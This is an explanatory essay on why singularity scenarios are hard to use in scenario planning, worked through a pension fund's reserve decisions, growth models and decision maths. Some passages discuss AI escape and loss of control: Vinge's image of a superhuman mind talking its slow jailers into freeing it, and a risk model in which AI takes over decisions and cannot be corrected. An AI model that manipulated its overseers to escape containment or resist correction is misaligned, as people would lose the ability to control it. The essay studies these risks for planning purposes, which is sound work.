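# Why scenario planners find singularity scenarios hard to use, and how these compare with catastrophe and no-singularity scenarios

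## What a planning scenario is and what it has to do

Scenario planning is a way of making long-range decisions when nobody can forecast reliably. Planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and check how a proposed decision would turn out in each. Governments and armed forces have worked this way since the 1950s, and companies since the late 1960s. A technological singularity is a change, usually caused by machines that surpass human intelligence, after which earlier rules of thumb about the future stop working. Some people expect it to lead to great abundance, others to human extinction. Planners who try to include a singularity scenario are told that nobody can know what follows a singularity, that clients will find the scenario implausible, and that it would not change present decisions.

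A pension fund's trustees must decide this year how much to hold for a worker who will retire in forty years and then draw $10,000 a year in today's money. For each year of her retirement, they divide $10,000 by (1 + r)^t, where r is the fund's yearly return above inflation and t is the number of years until the payment, and add up the results. If she lives for twenty years after retiring, they need to hold about $75,500 at a return of 2 per cent, or about $29,400 at 4 per cent. The trustees cannot look up r, and if their successors discover a shortfall in year thirty, it will be expensive to make up.

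Suppose that a singularity comes before she retires. If it ends in abundance, she may not need the pension, and she could have spent her contributions when she was young. If it ends in extinction, nobody will draw a pension. The reserve looks wasted in both cases. But trustees who emptied the fund for that reason would ruin her if no singularity came, so the safe course seems to be to keep running the fund without planning for one.

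### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, written to test decisions, whereas a forecast gives the trustees one expected path, perhaps with a margin of error. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, combines many earlier definitions into one. By this definition, scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it, are possible and plausible, take the form of a story, and come in sets of meaningful alternatives. The last part matters most in practice, because people easily mistake a single scenario for a forecast. Davis, describing Shell's approach, adds that scenarios are not preferences either, so a planner has to write up futures she would hate to live in.

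Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell through the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. In *Scenarios* (1985), he explained that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will look much like today. Most of the time it does, so people come to rely on forecasts, which then fail just when they are needed. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

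### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn developed the method to study nuclear war at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, where he worked from 1948 to 1961. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) describes his lectures, which lasted two or three days and included graphs of the casualties under various wartime conditions, one captioned "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". Kahn insisted that some outcomes were worse than others and that a government could act on the difference, while much public talk at the time treated nuclear war as total annihilation. A scenario can therefore be horrific and still be usable, though the wars Kahn compared had survivors. In France, meanwhile, the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger was building a separate school around the idea that good planning changes what people do in the present.

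Shell started using scenarios because its planning system no longer made sense. The system covered six years and was based on the assumption that current trends would continue, while the company's longer studies suggested that oil producers, not buyers, would set the terms. Wack and his colleague Edward Newland led the search for a better method. In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. In the second, enough energy somehow became available.

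The planners included the second family of scenarios largely so that managers would disbelieve it. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, depended on the industry finding very large reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own explorers put the chance at about 30 per cent for each individual province. It also depended on producing countries draining their reserves to suit their customers, and it left no spare capacity for a war or an accident. Managers who had taken steady expansion for granted could now see what they had been assuming. The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios.

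That episode made the method famous. Peter Schwartz, who had worked at Shell and co-founded a consultancy called the Global Business Network, then simplified it. An appendix to his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View* showed how to build four scenarios from two uncertainties. Spaniol and Rowland attribute the method's spread largely to this simplification, since a consultant could learn it quickly and apply it to any subject.

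### Building a set

Planners begin by separating predetermined elements from critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Critical uncertainties are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. Planners include the predetermined elements in every scenario and vary the critical uncertainties.

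For a pension fund the main predetermined element is demographic. Everyone who will retire in forty years is already alive and at work, or nearly so. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* puts demography among the few highly predictable parts of the future and treats longer lives as an uncertainty only at the margin. (That is a fair assumption in ordinary times. A singularity that transformed medicine, or killed everyone, would turn the trustees' firmest number into their loosest.)

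In the two-axis method, the trustees list everything that could affect the reserve, such as returns, inflation, wages, migration, tax law and lifespan. They rate each factor for importance and uncertainty, then pick two that score high on both and do not simply move together. These two become the axes of a grid. If the trustees choose returns and lifespan, the grid gives them four futures, and the promised $10,000 a year costs a different amount in each.

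| Sum needed today | Twenty years of retirement | Thirty years of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 2 per cent | $75,500 | $103,500 |
| Return of 4 per cent | $29,400 | $37,500 |

The trustees also write a story for each cell about how the world got there. The story for the top-right cell might be a long period of weak growth in ageing countries, in which savers compete for few good investments while medicine keeps improving. The trustees then test their options against each cell. A fixed pension backed by $75,500 is enough in three cells but falls short by more than a quarter in the fourth. A pension whose starting age rises with life expectancy removes most of the difference between the two columns, but is less generous. The long-life scenarios are decision-relevant, meaning they could change which of the available options is best.

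A singularity does not fit in any of the four cells. Returns and lifespans might both fall far outside the grid's ranges, or there might be no pensioners, and a promise to pay in dollars might no longer mean anything.

Wack had doubts about grids. His first attempt at one, at Shell's French company in 1970, crossed the supply of natural gas with the government's policy on oil. It produced four tidy futures, each with an obvious strategy, but gave no help in choosing among them. Shell's top managers reacted in much the same way to a broader set of scenarios a little later. Research into why each oil-producing country would pump or hold back did help, because it showed that several outcomes on the chart could not happen. The trustees can start with the grid, but most of the value lies in finding out what drives returns.

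Morphological analysis lets planners work with many factors instead of two. They list the factors and give each a few possible states. Six factors with three states each, for example, make 729 combinations. Planners then strike out the inconsistent ones and choose a handful of contrasting scenarios from the rest.

### Where the scenarios branch

Scenarios in a set normally share an opening and divide where a single forecast stops being reliable, because continuing with one forecast would hide how little anyone knows. The trustees can forecast next year's pension payments almost to the dollar, so they don't need scenarios for those, but their assumptions about returns have to differ almost from the start.

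The branching point moves as planners learn. By 1973 Shell's team regarded the oil disruption as predetermined and included it in their surprise-free scenario, leaving open its date, the size of the price rise and the reactions of governments. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Wack used these to measure regret, the difference in a given future between the result of the chosen option and that of the best option. For example, he could consider how much Shell would regret having stopped building refineries if the crisis did not come.

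Some writers claim that the singularity has a prediction horizon, a point beyond which nothing useful can be said. This differs from a branching point. Planners write scenarios when they can no longer forecast, but they couldn't write useful ones beyond a prediction horizon, if there is one.

### Four tests

Planners usually hold a scenario to four tests. It should be internally consistent. A scenario with forty years of 4 per cent returns in an economy that does not grow, for example, needs an explanation of where the money comes from. It should also be plausible, meaning that the future it describes could come about by an intelligible route. This is a judgment that planners dispute, not a probability. Finally, it should challenge what the people using it already believe, and it should be relevant to the decision they have to make.

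Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, mention all four qualities among others, but concede that the field has no standard, objective criteria for a good scenario. Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Wack found that managers who see only alien futures reject the whole exercise, so he always included one scenario that resembled their own outlook. Chermack and colleagues report that the leadership of NASA's Johnson Space Center turned down a set of scenarios in 2006, partly because many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic; private companies have since carried NASA's astronauts to orbit.

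Most complaints about singularity scenarios are that they fail one of these tests, though never the test of being challenging. If nothing can be known about the aftermath, nobody can check an account of it for consistency. Clients who call a scenario far-fetched are denying its plausibility, and trustees who would hold the same reserve regardless are denying its relevance.

### Does scenario planning work?

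Many organisations use scenario planning, but few researchers have tested it. Shell's reputation rests mainly on accounts by its own planners, and even Wack admitted that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Other success stories are also anecdotal. The parcel company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001 after its managers had worked through a scenario of deregulated, global markets. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* offers this example but concedes that there is almost no evidence beyond such anecdotes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* dismisses success stories as extremely weak evidence because they don't show when the method fails.

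The closest thing to a test on the trustees' kind of decision comes from American transport planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three workshops in which experts judged investments in roads, ports and railways over a thirty-year horizon, before and after using two-axis scenarios. The experts changed many of their judgments but became neither more nor less confident overall; in one workshop, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. In another, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and keeping funds flexible, and the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

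The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had the same effect. Nor does anyone know whether the flexible choices were better. But experts who had worked with only one scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it and away from those that did not. If that holds generally, leaving a kind of future out of a set of scenarios may steer planners away from investments that would suit it.

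In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) gave players a business simulation that they could win only by changing strategy. Scenario analysis helped players change, but it helped less when they had done very well with the old strategy, and people with that kind of success tend to run organisations. The European Environment Agency reviewed the research and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates claim, and only limited signs that scenarios make decisions more robust. It also found that scenarios have less effect when they identify threats that have no viable response, which could easily be true of an extinction scenario.

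### Four kinds of future

Vinge (2005), the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularise the technological singularity, recommended using scenarios rather than relying on any single projection, even his own. In a talk to software engineers, he discussed a singularity alongside a collapse of all computing, a permanent levelling-off of hardware, and ubiquitous law enforcement. He admitted that such a set cannot cover every surprise.

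The trustees can usefully divide scenarios by what happens to the pension. In a benign singularity, one that ends in great abundance for people, the worker is alive and may not need it. In an extinction scenario, nobody is left to receive it. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster of any size after which institutions survive or people can rebuild them, so the worker still needs the money, but the fund may have lost much of it. A no-singularity scenario is any future without a singularity, whether growth is steady, stalls or collapses repeatedly. The last two kinds overlap because a recoverable catastrophe is an event and a no-singularity scenario is a long-run course, so a pandemic or a war can happen in a world that never has a singularity. The trustees' table, with its returns of 2 and 4 per cent, covers only no-singularity scenarios.

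## What a singularity is and how far it blocks prediction

Before adding a singularity to their table, the trustees would have to know what one is, and people use the word for at least three different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools: the event horizon, the intelligence explosion and accelerating change. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, associates these with Vinge, the mathematician I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, respectively. The ideas are separable, because growth could speed up for a century without anyone building a machine cleverer than a person, and much of the future could still be predictable if such a machine appeared.

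### Three meanings

Vinge treats the singularity as a limit on what people can know about the future. In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, either in machines or by enhancing themselves, and that their old models of the world would then be useless. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that honest extrapolation led to something unknowable within decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was right that prediction fails at the singularity, planners can plan only for the years before it.

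Good's version of the singularity is defined by its cause, machines that design better machines. In a 1965 article that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

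That argument does not imply that the aftermath is unknowable. Good's proviso is even the kind of branching point planners look for, because a machine that stays under control could lead to the trustees' benign singularity, while one that does not could lead to their extinction scenario.

The argument also has a gap. A cleverer designer faces harder problems once the easy improvements have gone. Engineers have had better computers to work with for decades, for example, yet chips did not start improving faster as a result. An explosion follows only if each gain in ability outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the process into three loops, in which AI improves its own software, the design of chips, and the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, because it only requires training new models, while the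 production loop has to wait for new factories. Planners can therefore ask which loops would have to close and how long each would take. (AI already helps with some AI research; how much it speeds the work up is a matter for measurement.)

Kurzweil defines the singularity in terms of a trend in technological growth. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each technology builds on the last, so the curves add up to endless exponential growth (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He calls this the law of accelerating returns and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

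Kurzweil's view is nearly the opposite of Vinge's, because Kurzweil thinks the future is regular enough to predict by extending a curve. Trustees who believed him could keep their method and replace 2 or 4 per cent with a higher number. But an exponential curve never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it rises by the same percentage every year, and a singularity requires the percentage itself to rise.

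### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Let Y be the size of the economy, and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the economy grows at the rate a for ever. If b is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster, which makes it larger still. The solution, where Y0 is the size of the economy today, is

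Y(t) = (Y0^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero, the economy becomes infinite, which happens at

t = 1/(a b Y0^b)

If today's economy has size 1 and a is 0.02, current growth is 2 per cent a year. With these values, the economy becomes infinite after 100 years if b is 0.5, after 125 years if b is 0.4, and never if b is zero.

| b | Growth today | After 10 years | After 40 years | After 90 years | Infinite after |
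|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 20% | 100 years |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 125 years |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | never |

A singularity is hard to date from growth figures. After ten years the three economies' growth rates differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, whereas Wack's five American forecasters missed growth in a single year by almost four points. Nobody could tell the rows apart from data that noisy, and the figures don't separate clearly until most of the century has passed. If b is really 0.1, the date moves out to 500 years. Raising the starting rate a from 0.02 to 0.025 brings the date in the top row forward from 100 years to 80.

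But the trustees may not need to know the date. When their worker retires in forty years, growth in the top row has reached only 3.3 per cent. If returns roughly follow growth, then even with a singularity a century away, returns would stay within the range of the trustees' existing table until after she had started drawing her pension. A smooth acceleration is a problem for them only if the singularity is close.

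Economists have tried to work out what b depends on. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, helps to produce both goods and new technology. In one of these, technology follows an equation of the same form as the one above, with

b = ξ/(1 − α) − β

Here α is the weight of capital in producing goods, ξ is its weight in research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth explodes if b is positive, is exponential if b is exactly zero, and is slower than exponential if b is negative, unless the population grows.

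If machines can replace researchers and capital's weight in producing goods stays at about a third, the formula implies that growth explodes when ξ divided by β is more than two-thirds. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of this ratio for human researchers. For the economy as a whole, one estimate is about a third, and another is about three-fifths after allowing for a fall in the average researcher's ability as more people entered research. For semiconductors, the ratio is about five if the industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere. With the economy-wide estimates, b is below zero, and with the semiconductor estimate it is far above zero, but the ratio for AI researchers could differ from all of these.

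If machines can also replace workers in producing goods, α approaches 1, the first term of the formula grows without limit, and b is positive for almost any values of the rest. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. They do not say how likely either kind of automation is.

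No real economy becomes infinite. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. About seventeen months before the infinite date, the economy in the top row would be 5,000 times its present size. If energy use had risen in step with output, the economy could be using all of that sunlight, and the equation would already have stopped describing it. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, so scarcity need not stop growth from accelerating for a long time. But where machines cannot substitute for a resource, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people or machines learn to use it better.

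This removes the infinity, but the problem remains because an economy thousands of times larger than today's is still well outside the trustees' table. Vinge (2005) borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics to mean a place where some regularity breaks down, whether or not anything becomes infinite there.

### Dates and growth rates that failed

The American historian Henry Adams gave an early date for a singularity. In 1904 he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended the law to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that by 1909 he had concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. No measure of progress had become vertical by the end of that year.

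Adams found a quantity that was growing quickly and assumed that its growth would continue and that everything else would keep up. Vinge and Kurzweil relied similarly on the improvement of computer chips. Trammell and Korinek describe world population growth over the million years before modern times as arguably close to explosive. Anyone who had fitted the equation to it could have calculated a date when the population would become infinite, but growth slowed instead. Adams's failure shows that a curve can fit the past well and still give a useless date. Like Good's, it does not show that a singularity is impossible.

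Kurzweil also made a testable claim about economic growth, writing in January 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, early in the housing bubble, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

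In a book published in 2024, he argued that growth seems to be missing because official statistics leave out most of the value of digital products. A computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million and counted for that much in the national accounts. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for a few hundred dollars. He may be right that people are better off than the figures suggest. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that this value cannot help public finances unless it generates taxable transactions. Pension funds have the same problem, because their investments earn nothing from services that people use free, and retirees cannot pay rent with those services.

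The forecasts have since become bolder. The same article quotes Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends by the middle of 2027, and possibly triple-digit growth in about five years. The article also fits a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020. It finds that 5 per cent growth in a single quarter would be unremarkable, but 10 per cent would be far outside the usual range.

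Ordinary growth figures are weaker evidence against a singularity than they look. Trammell and Korinek report that the economic changes expected before a singularity have not appeared: growth is not rising, and capital has not become a close substitute for labour. But an explosion that began inside AI research might barely show in economic statistics until shortly before it transformed the economy, so trustees who watched only those statistics could have very little warning.

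### Vinge's argument for a horizon

If growth models cannot supply a date, they do at least describe something on the way to it. Vinge denied that anyone could describe what came afterwards. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, said that events beyond a singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

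1. Minds greater than ours will decide what happens.
2. We cannot model such minds.
3. Long-range planning is therefore impractical once they appear.

The claim that a singularity is unpredictable "by definition" deserves some suspicion. If the word simply means an event beyond which nobody can foresee anything, the claim is true, but it leaves open whether building greater minds would cause such an event. An argument that it would has to rest on claims about the minds themselves.

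Vinge based his claim that greater minds will decide events on competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that people who forbid it merely let someone else have it first. He also thought no one could keep a greater mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

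Critics replied that intelligence is not the same as power. The cleverest people seldom govern countries, and a superhuman mind might not want to. If it did, it would need money, materials and people's cooperation, and it would have to wait for experiments to run and factories to be built. Another science fiction writer, Sterling (2004), made the related point in the talk *The Singularity* that progress was uneven. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks had not, and the world was running short of water.

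These are better reasons to expect delay than to expect people to stay in charge. A capable machine could earn money and win cooperation, and a company under pressure from rivals might hand over one decision after another without any machine seizing control. Delay still matters a great deal to planners because it lengthens the period in which people make the decisions.

Vinge argues by analogy with animals that we cannot model such minds. He called a mind like ours but much faster "weakly superhuman", and one that differs in kind "strongly superhuman". A dog's mind that lived through a thousand years at enormous speed would still not arrive at a human insight. The horizon depends on strongly superhuman minds, because although a million very fast engineers would be alarming, people could still understand what they were trying to do.

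One weakness of the analogy is that the gap between a person and a greater mind may be unlike the gap between a flatworm and a person. A flatworm misses the point of opera because it has no abstract thought at all, whereas people can follow explanations of things they could never have invented, and groups of them run systems that no member fully understands. Nobody has met a strongly superhuman mind, so neither side can settle the question with an example.

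People can often predict what a mind will achieve even when they cannot follow its reasoning. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict her next move but can safely bet that she will win. Likewise, someone who knew a superhuman mind's aims could predict a good deal about how it would change the world. Its makers would presumably try to choose those aims, and if they succeeded, the aims would be some guide to what followed. If they failed without noticing, predictions based on the intended aims would fail too.

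Some constraints would hold whatever the mind wanted. As far as physicists know, it could not send a signal faster than light. Its supply of energy and matter would be finite, and some computing problems would take impractically long on any machine. Several such minds with different aims would have to trade, bargain or fight over scarce things, and economists know something about how competitors behave in those situations. Sterling guessed that there would be several singularities on different schedules, and that most things would seem banal to the people living through them. He also complained that enthusiasts never define intelligence, which makes it easy to "divide by zero" and get infinite speed.

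Limits like these rule out some futures, but those that remain differ greatly from one another. The trustees can be confident that energy will be limited, but they cannot infer from this that anyone will honour a promise to pay $10,000 a year. Competition is a less dependable guide than physics, because a single mind that had eliminated its rivals would face no competition.

Vinge himself speculated about what lies beyond the horizon. In the 1993 paper he described beings that could copy and merge parts of their minds and communicate far faster than speech allows. He also thought that people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might not be clear. Choosing better initial conditions requires some idea of what they lead to, so his advice would be pointless if the horizon blocked all prediction.

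Planning could still be practical even if greater minds decided events and nobody could model them. People can be unsure what will happen and still think some outcomes more likely than others, as they do before most elections. Scenario planners need only a few distinct outcomes and some reason to think each could occur.

Vinge's argument holds only in a narrower form, as a claim that planners cannot predict the details of what follows a singularity. A planner can still distinguish futures in which people survive from those in which they do not, and futures in which property and contracts persist from those in which they lapse. But she has no basis for estimating the rate of return fifteen years after a singularity. The trustees therefore cannot fill in the cells of their table, though they can still separate abundance, extinction and the other outcomes.

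### Fast and slow take-off

How much people can plan also depends on how long take-off lasts. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a take-off soft if it takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. He called it hard if it happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, without obvious warning. He thought a hard take-off was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". An intelligence explosion could be soft or hard, depending on how quickly each round of improvement follows the last.

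*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes a 2008 interview in which he explained why he took the hard version seriously. He argued that Stone Age people could invent new ways of hunting far faster than animals could evolve defences, and that something cleverer than people might outpace humans just as badly. He also said the Slammer computer worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine in the world within about twenty minutes. Most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hundred-hour take-off very unlikely.

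The worm is a poor guide to most of the economy, because it only had to copy itself onto existing computers. Software alone could still change the pace of research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software became as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Ten million extra researchers could not find out in a week how a drug affects people after five years. A take-off could therefore be fast in software but slow in medicine, the field that would change how long the trustees have to pay a pension.

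Vinge accepted that planning was possible in a slow take-off. He told Orban that if the transition took years, people's actions would clearly affect the outcome. People would also have time to become more intelligent, through better tools or medicine, so the unintelligibility of greater minds might not matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made this last point to him in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he intended to keep up with the rise in intelligence and expected everything to be quite clear to him along the way.

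Moravec compares a prediction horizon to the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship moves towards it. Planners would not need to see past it today if they could keep revising their scenarios as changes unfolded. This would be of little help to people who did not take part in those changes. Vinge found it unsettling that one part of society might absorb immense changes and leave the rest behind. A pension fund could have members in both groups.

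He also said that nobody could trace causes well enough to know which developments were most dangerous, and he distrusted self-appointed experts who claimed they could. For planning, he preferred to draw on the judgment of the hundreds of millions of people connected by the internet. In 2005 he similarly proposed that researchers work openly on tools that amplify human intelligence, so that people could keep up with events and perhaps retain some control. He conceded that this might not slow the transition.

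Once a hard take-off started, there would be no time for any of this. People could still prepare beforehand, as they do for earthquakes.

### A break caused by expectation

People may also react to a singularity before it comes, or even if it never comes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society that people cause by expecting a technological one. A sound bank can fail in a similar way if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. People who thought superhuman machines were inevitable might begin to act as though the machines had already arrived.

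Jedlička reserves the term for reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation would not qualify. Such a reaction might stop AI from advancing and make the forecast of a singularity self-defeating, or the technological singularity might follow anyway. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe a transformation is coming also feel pressure to get there first, which may bring it closer. Planners therefore cannot assume that public alarm will only slow AI down.

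Jedlička bases his case on social theory and historical analogy, and he admits that the timing of major upheavals is hard to predict. He also has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. His proposal is still unusually convenient for planners, because everything in it happens before Vinge's horizon, among people whose motives planners can study.

The trustees could write such a scenario now. Suppose many of the fund's younger members come to believe they will be either rich or dead before retirement, and stop paying in. The fund still owes pensions to its retired members and has to sell investments to pay them. If other funds are selling for the same reason, prices fall and the reserve shrinks further. The fund could run short of money even if nobody had built a superhuman machine.

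## Whether a singularity scenario can change a present decision

The trustees could agree that a singularity might come before their worker retires and still refuse to write a scenario about it. They would argue that a scenario matters to a decision only if the options turn out differently in it. Since the pension would not matter after either abundance or extinction, they could ignore both futures and plan for the others.

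This argument would hold even if there were no prediction horizon and the trustees knew exactly what a singularity would bring. It would also hold if a singularity were likely.

### When a future cancels out

Suppose the trustees are choosing between two options, A and B, and the probability of a singularity is q. Let A_N be the value of option A if no singularity comes and A_S its value if one does, and likewise for B. The expected advantage of A over B is

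(1 − q)(A_N − B_N) + q(A_S − B_S)

If both options are worth the same after a singularity, the second term is zero. The first term has the same sign for every q below 1, so a more likely singularity shrinks A's advantage without reversing it. For example, the trustees might have two ways to invest $10 million. Without a singularity, one pays $40 million and the other $35 million in today's value. After a singularity, both pay nothing. If q is 0.1, the better investment is ahead by $4.5 million. If q is 0.9, it is ahead by only $0.5 million, but the trustees should still choose it.

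*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives the same result for asset prices. The price of an asset is its expected payment, with each possible future weighted by how much investors would value money in it. Nobody values money after an extinction, and money might also be worthless in a world where everyone already has everything they want. Both futures would then get a weight of zero, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the other futures. But the price of each asset falls as these two futures become more likely. An investor choosing between two bonds that pay on the same date can therefore ignore this kind of singularity, but it still matters when deciding whether to buy bonds at all.

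The trustees face the second kind of decision when they consider building a reserve. Suppose it costs $10 million now and pays $40 million later, unless a singularity comes first, in which case the $10 million is gone. In millions of dollars, the expected gain from building it is

40(1 − q) − 10 = 30 − 40q

The reserve is worth building as long as q is below 0.75. The possibility of a singularity affects this decision because the trustees would pay for the reserve before the singularity came, with $10 million that the fund's members could otherwise have enjoyed spending.

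Even so, the possibility of a singularity makes little difference to this decision. If q rises from zero to 0.1, the expected gain falls from $30 million to $26 million. Trustees could disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent and still all choose to build the reserve. The chance would matter more if the reserve paid only $15 million, because the trustees should then drop it once q passed one-third.

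Trustees who have already promised a pension have even less reason to think about q. They still need $75,500 to pay $10,000 a year at a return of 2 per cent, because they will have to keep the promise in exactly those futures where no singularity has come. The likelihood of a singularity matters more to the worker, who is still deciding how much of her pay to put into a pension.

### Acts that change the odds

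So far q has been a fact about the world that the trustees could do nothing about. Suppose they could instead spend the $10 million on a grant for safety research that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If avoiding extinction is worth V million dollars, the expected gain from the grant is

0.001V − 10

The grant breaks even if V is 10,000, which means that avoiding extinction is worth $10 billion. American regulators have used roughly $10 million a life when weighing safety rules, and at that rate $10 billion is the value of a thousand lives. Even trustees who cared only about their own members could justify the grant if the fund had more than a thousand of them. A 5 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected gain from the reserve by only $2 million, but the grant has no purpose unless extinction is possible.

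The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is doubtful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, cites an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. If every $10 million had worked as well as the trustees' grant, that year's spending would have cut the risk by half a percentage point, and $1 billion would cut it by ten points. Nobody has measured an effect like that. If the grant lowered the risk by only one in a million, avoiding extinction would have to be worth $10 trillion to justify it. At the same value of $10 million per life, that is only a million lives, so a government might make the grant when the trustees would not.

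Growiec and Prettner also set out where an act could change the odds. By transformative AI they mean AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assign a probability to each of four steps: such AI arrives (p1), it takes over the important decisions (p2), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p3), or its goals start out right but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p4). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then

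p1 × p2 × [p3 + (1 − p3) × p4]

With invented values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this comes to 11 per cent. Research that cut p3 from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower it to 9 per cent. Keeping people in charge of more decisions, so that p2 fell from 0.5 to 0.4 while p3 stayed at 0.3, would lower it to 8.8 per cent. A planner can therefore write scenarios that branch at each step and ask what her client could do there.

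Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, similarly recommends judging strategies largely by their effect on existential risk, meaning extinction or permanent ruin, in scenarios that differ in factors such as when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. These factors interact, so someone might want transformative AI to take twenty years rather than five, but prefer five if making it safe turned out to be easy.

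The group also warns against judging strategies by extinction risk alone. A wave of AI-generated misinformation would not kill everyone, but it might leave a society less able to deal with something that could. An accident might have the opposite effect by frightening people into taking precautions. Holding the risk steady is also not enough, because a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

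Convergence Analysis also observes that one actor may be able to influence what another must take as given. Pension trustees cannot decide whether anyone builds transformative AI, but an AI company or a government can at least influence it. The extinction scenario may therefore be irrelevant when a planner works for a pension fund, but the most important scenario when her client is a government or an AI company.

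### What might survive a benign singularity

The cancellation argument also assumes that abundance makes everyone's earlier choices irrelevant, but whether it does depends on who owns the abundance. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households then have a reason to save more beforehand, and they accept lower returns on their investments, because they are competing for a larger share. In his summary of the paper, Maresca adds that this means less consumption in the short term, and that he makes no strong claims about whether people are better off.

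If Maresca is right, the worker should put more into her pension because of a possible singularity, whereas the reserve example suggested putting in less. His conclusion assumes that property survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that governments might nationalise the companies that build transformative AI, or the companies might give away most of their profits.

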